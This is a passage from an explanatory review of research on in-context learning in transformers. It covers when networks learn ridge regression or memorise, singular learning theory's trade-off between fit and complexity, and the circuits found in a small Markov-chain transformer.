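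In this range, the network doesn't approach the predictor with the lowest training loss, even with more training. We therefore can't predict the inner algorithm from the training objective alone. The course of training or the limits of the network must also matter.

A smaller, four-layer transformer had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 functions. Raventós and colleagues used it to check whether networks above the threshold were simply undertrained. Below 1,024 functions, the step at which the network came closest to ridge regression, before turning towards memorisation, grew roughly as M^0.47, where M is the number of functions. If this rule continued to hold, four times as many functions would delay the turn by less than a factor of two. But networks above the threshold did not turn towards memorisation, even when trained four times as long. This suggests that training itself proceeds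 differently on the two sides of the threshold.

The threshold also roughly doubled each time the number of inputs doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but made predictions worse. Making the small transformer deeper or wider raised it, as one would expect if a larger network can memorise more functions.

*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) brings these experiments closer to the exact theories. It describes a single layer of linear attention, with the number of training tasks, the prompt length and the number of inputs as explicit parameters.

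### Generalising first and memorising later

A network that has learned to use its context can lose this ability. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) showed this on a synthetic classification task that a network could solve either by using the labelled examples in the prompt or by storing the labels in its weights. In-context learning appeared first and then often faded with longer training. The algorithm a network runs at the end of training may therefore differ from the one it ran earlier.

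*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* studies the same effect in regression, using a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million parameters. With 16 to 128 training functions, the loss on new functions fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose again as the network specialised. With 362 or more, the network came close to ridge regression and stayed there. Networks trained on 182 or 256 functions finished between these two outcomes.

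These numbers are far below Raventós and colleagues' thresholds, although both experiments used eight inputs and 16 examples. The experiments differed in their networks, noise, length of training and definition of the threshold. Raventós and colleagues defined it by which way further training moved the network, while in the later study it was defined by where training ended. So the threshold depends on more than the regression task.

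The later study also analysed the networks' outputs without using either predictor. It recorded every network's predictions on 512 sequences throughout training and identified the main directions in which they varied. The second most important direction separated ridge regression from memorisation. Networks trained on few functions moved straight towards memorisation, while those trained on somewhat more approached ridge regression first. The two main directions accounted for only 27.5% of the variation, so they leave out much of what changed during training.

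### Fit against complexity

One explanation for the detour is that ridge regression fits the training data slightly worse but is simpler. Early in training simplicity matters more, and later the better fit wins. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, gives a formula for this trade-off. Each candidate solution has a cost of approximately

n · loss + λ · log n,

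where n is the number of training samples, and the solution with the lower cost has the higher posterior probability.

The local learning coefficient λ measures complexity by counting only weight changes that affect the loss. For example, the two-weight network f(x) = uvx computes y = 2x whenever uv = 2. Moving along the curve uv = 2 changes both weights but not the output, so the network has one effective parameter there instead of two. Its λ on that curve is 1/2, the same as for an ordinary one-parameter model.

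Suppose a simple solution has a loss L of 0.12 and λ = 20, and a complex one has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 100. With n = 1,000 samples, nL + λ ln n is about 258 for the simple solution and 791 for the complex one, so the simple solution, with the lower value, is preferred. The complex one is preferred only above about 43,000 samples. If the losses differed by only 0.002, this would take about 527,000 samples.

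The same reasoning should apply to the number of training functions. With more functions, ridge regression comes closer to the best possible training loss, so memorising reduces the loss by less. Memorising should also become more complex because the network has more functions to store. The network should therefore memorise directly when there are few functions, take a detour through ridge regression when there are an intermediate number, and stay near ridge regression for a very long time when there are many.

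*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* tests both parts of the argument. The difference in loss did shrink as the number of functions grew. To estimate λ, the researchers made small random changes to the trained weights and measured how much the loss rose. As predicted, the estimate for memorising networks grew and passed the estimate for ridge regression at about the point where the detour began. But the estimate for memorising networks stopped growing above 32 functions, which the theory had not predicted. The researchers suggest that these networks may have memorised incompletely.

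This is moderate support. The theory explains the order of events, and the measurement of λ could have contradicted it. But the detour was already known, and the formula didn't predict when it would begin or end. The researchers could measure λ only for networks that training had produced, so they have no estimate of how complex memorisation would be with thousands of functions.

The theory also has a gap. The formula describes Bayesian inference with n samples, but the networks learned by stochastic gradient descent, for which no one has derived a corresponding formula. Taken literally, the formula implies that memorisation always takes over eventually, but networks above the threshold showed no sign of moving away from ridge regression. Possible reasons include limited capacity and too little training, but the paper does not establish which apply.

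One account of the classification case does not involve complexity. According to the same paper, a 2024 analysis by Chan and colleagues proposed that in-context predictions are at first more accurate for rare classes, and that predictions from stored labels become more accurate once the network has seen enough data. If so, the network uses whichever method is more accurate at the time.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, apply the trade-off to a network's predictions. They treat training as Bayesian updating of the probability of each strategy, based on its fit and complexity. In this model, the network's output is the average of the strategies' predictions, weighted by their probabilities. For a network trained only on y = 3x and y = −x, the memorising predictor gives 9 on the running example, and ridge regression with the same noise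 gives 5. If ridge regression has probability 0.75 and memorising 0.25, the network's prediction is 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 9 = 6.

This comes close to one theory for both kinds of learning. During training, evidence from many prompts changes the weight of each strategy, and within a prompt, evidence from the examples changes the weight of each possible function. However, the theory describes the network's outputs, not how it computes them. A network could predict 6 by running a separate mechanism for each of two strategies and averaging their outputs, or by running one mechanism that carries out neither strategy perfectly.

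### Four algorithms in one small transformer

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from K fixed Markov chains with ten symbols each. The network can generalise by using statistics of the current sequence, or it can identify which of the K chains produced the sequence and use that chain's stored probabilities. In either case it can count single symbols or pairs of neighbouring symbols. In the sequence A B A B A, A is the most common symbol, but the pairs show that B always follows A.

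Together these choices give four algorithms, and the network's outputs matched each of them at some stage of training or for some value of K. The network always began by counting single symbols in the current sequence. With few chains, it then switched to memorising. With many, it switched abruptly to counting pairs, which lets it predict new chains as well as possible. With an intermediate number, it counted pairs for a while before memorising.

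To find the mechanism behind each algorithm, Gibson and colleagues treated the network as a set of connections between its layers. They replaced the signal on one connection at a time with its average value and measured how much the output changed. The connections that mattered formed four different circuits. The network uses an induction head when it generalises from pairs. When it memorises from pairs, it builds a vector that identifies the chain, and later layers use this vector to look up the right probabilities. The vector resembles the task vectors others have found in language models.

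Two thresholds in the number of chains separate the outcomes. Gibson and colleagues attribute the lower threshold to which circuit forms first. Above it, the induction head forms before the memorising circuit, and the amount of training it needs doesn't depend on the number of chains. They attribute the upper threshold to limited capacity, since above it the network can't reliably store and retrieve any of the chains.

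Between the thresholds, generalisation is temporary. It lasts longer as K approaches the upper threshold, roughly in proportion to

1/(K₂ − K)²,

where K₂ is the upper threshold. Halving the distance to the threshold makes generalisation last about four times as long. If K is above K₂, they expect the network to generalise indefinitely.

This may answer the question that singular learning theory left open. A network may stay with the general solution, however long it trains, because it lacks the capacity for the other one. Gibson and colleagues present the upper threshold as a hypothesis, and they studied Markov chains, so the explanation still needs testing on the original regression problem. It does fit Raventós and colleagues' finding that the threshold rises when a small transformer gets more layers or width.

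They also worked out how an induction head forms in a simplified transformer without MLPs, and derived how the time this takes depends on training sequence length. The prediction held for a standard transformer. This is better evidence than a curve fitted to the standard transformer itself would be, though both networks learned the same kind of task.

Neither of the two circuits for pairs obviously performs gradient descent, so a theory of how training produces inner algorithms needn't assume that they are gradient descent.

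### From small networks to language models

These theories are hard to extend to language models because text has no list of tasks. Raventós and colleagues could choose M, the number of training tasks, but they note that it is unclear how to divide a large body of text into tasks or measure its diversity. Without a value for M, their threshold can't be used to predict what a language model will do.

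Researchers can still look for stages in training. The Alignment Forum post *stagewise development in neural networks* describes two studies that used measures from singular learning theory to detect stages automatically, one in a language model with 3 million parameters and the other in a regression transformer with 50,000. In language models, the loss also drops suddenly when induction heads form. Zhang, Singh and colleagues observe that such loss curves look like a mixture of the sudden drops they found with small starting weights and the smooth decay they found with large ones. This resemblance doesn't show that the equations for linear attention describe a language model.

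Other work applies measurements from the theory of linear networks, rather than its equations, to non-linear ones. *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers* derives staged learning from the covariance of the inputs and treats the resting points of training as learned algorithms. It then uses quantities suggested by this theory, such as the rank of the weight matrices over time, to study two phenomena in non-linear networks. One is the sudden appearance of in-context learning in transformers without MLPs. The other is grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and only much later learns to generalise. The regression experiments showed the reverse order, so a general theory would have to explain both.

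Broader theories of deep learning don't yet treat training and the algorithm it produces as one process. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, covers optimisation, generalisation and in-context learning in one book, but describes the field as "a family of partially overlapping explanatory programs". For example, a theorem about very wide networks may explain why training converges without explaining how the network learns useful features. Nested Learning describes architectures and optimisers in the same terms, but this doesn't by itself predict which inner algorithm training will produce.

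### Differences that a joint theory has to allow for

Even when inner learning is well understood, it differs from training in almost every practical respect. Raventós and colleagues' eight-layer transformer is a good example when it has learned ridge regression:

| | Training | Inner learning |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | 500,000 | One pass through 8 layers |
| Data | 128 million prompts | At most 15 examples before the last query |
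| What changes | All the network's weights | Internal vectors, which may encode an estimate of 8 numbers |
| Loss | Squared error over all prompts | Squared error on one prompt, plus a penalty |
| What remains afterwards | The trained weights | Nothing that affects the next prompt |
| Source of the method | Researchers choose the optimiser | Training determines the algorithm |

The two losses also have different shapes. Ridge regression has a single minimum, and gradient descent with a suitable step size moves steadily towards it. The training loss of even one layer of linear attention has points that aren't minima but where the gradient is zero, which cause long plateaus. A convergence proof for the inner regression problem therefore doesn't carry over to training.

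The number of steps also matters. An optimiser can take thousands of small steps to train a network, but a transformer with eight layers can't run an inner algorithm that needs thousands of layers. This favours methods that need fewer steps inside the network, such as GD++ or Newton's iteration, even when plain gradient descent would be good enough to train it.

The inner algorithm depends more on training than training depends on it. Changing the functions used in training can turn the inner algorithm from ridge regression into memorisation, but nothing in a prompt changes the optimiser. The inner algorithm still has some influence on training, because each training step depends on the network's current errors. In Zhang, Singh and colleagues' theory, once the inner algorithm handles the direction with the greatest variance, the remaining error comes from the other directions and drives the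 next stage of training.

These differences mean that training and inner learning can't be treated as the same algorithm at two scales, but a common theory could still cover both if they share principles. A theory of gradient descent already covers problems with different losses, numbers of parameters and numbers of steps.

Both processes plausibly learn the directions of greatest variance first, but their timing follows different rules. For two directions with variances of 0.4 and 0.1, an inner algorithm that runs plain gradient descent with small steps needs about four times as many steps for the weaker direction, because the error in each direction shrinks at a rate proportional to its variance. When training builds a layer with separate key and query matrices, the weaker direction takes about 16 times as long, because the time grows with the inverse square of the variance. The theory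 derives this inverse-square rule from the way the layer multiplies its weights.

The trade-off between fit and complexity may be another shared principle. With few examples in a prompt, ridge regression stays close to its prior, and with more it follows the data. Similarly, a network may stay close to a simple solution early in training and later adopt a more complex one that fits better. The parallel is less exact, because ridge regression follows from Bayes' rule, while the claim about training relies on applying a Bayesian formula to a process that isn't Bayesian. To test the principle properly, researchers could estimate the complexity and capacity limits of a new architecture, use them to predict how many training tasks it needs before it generalises permanently, and only then train it.
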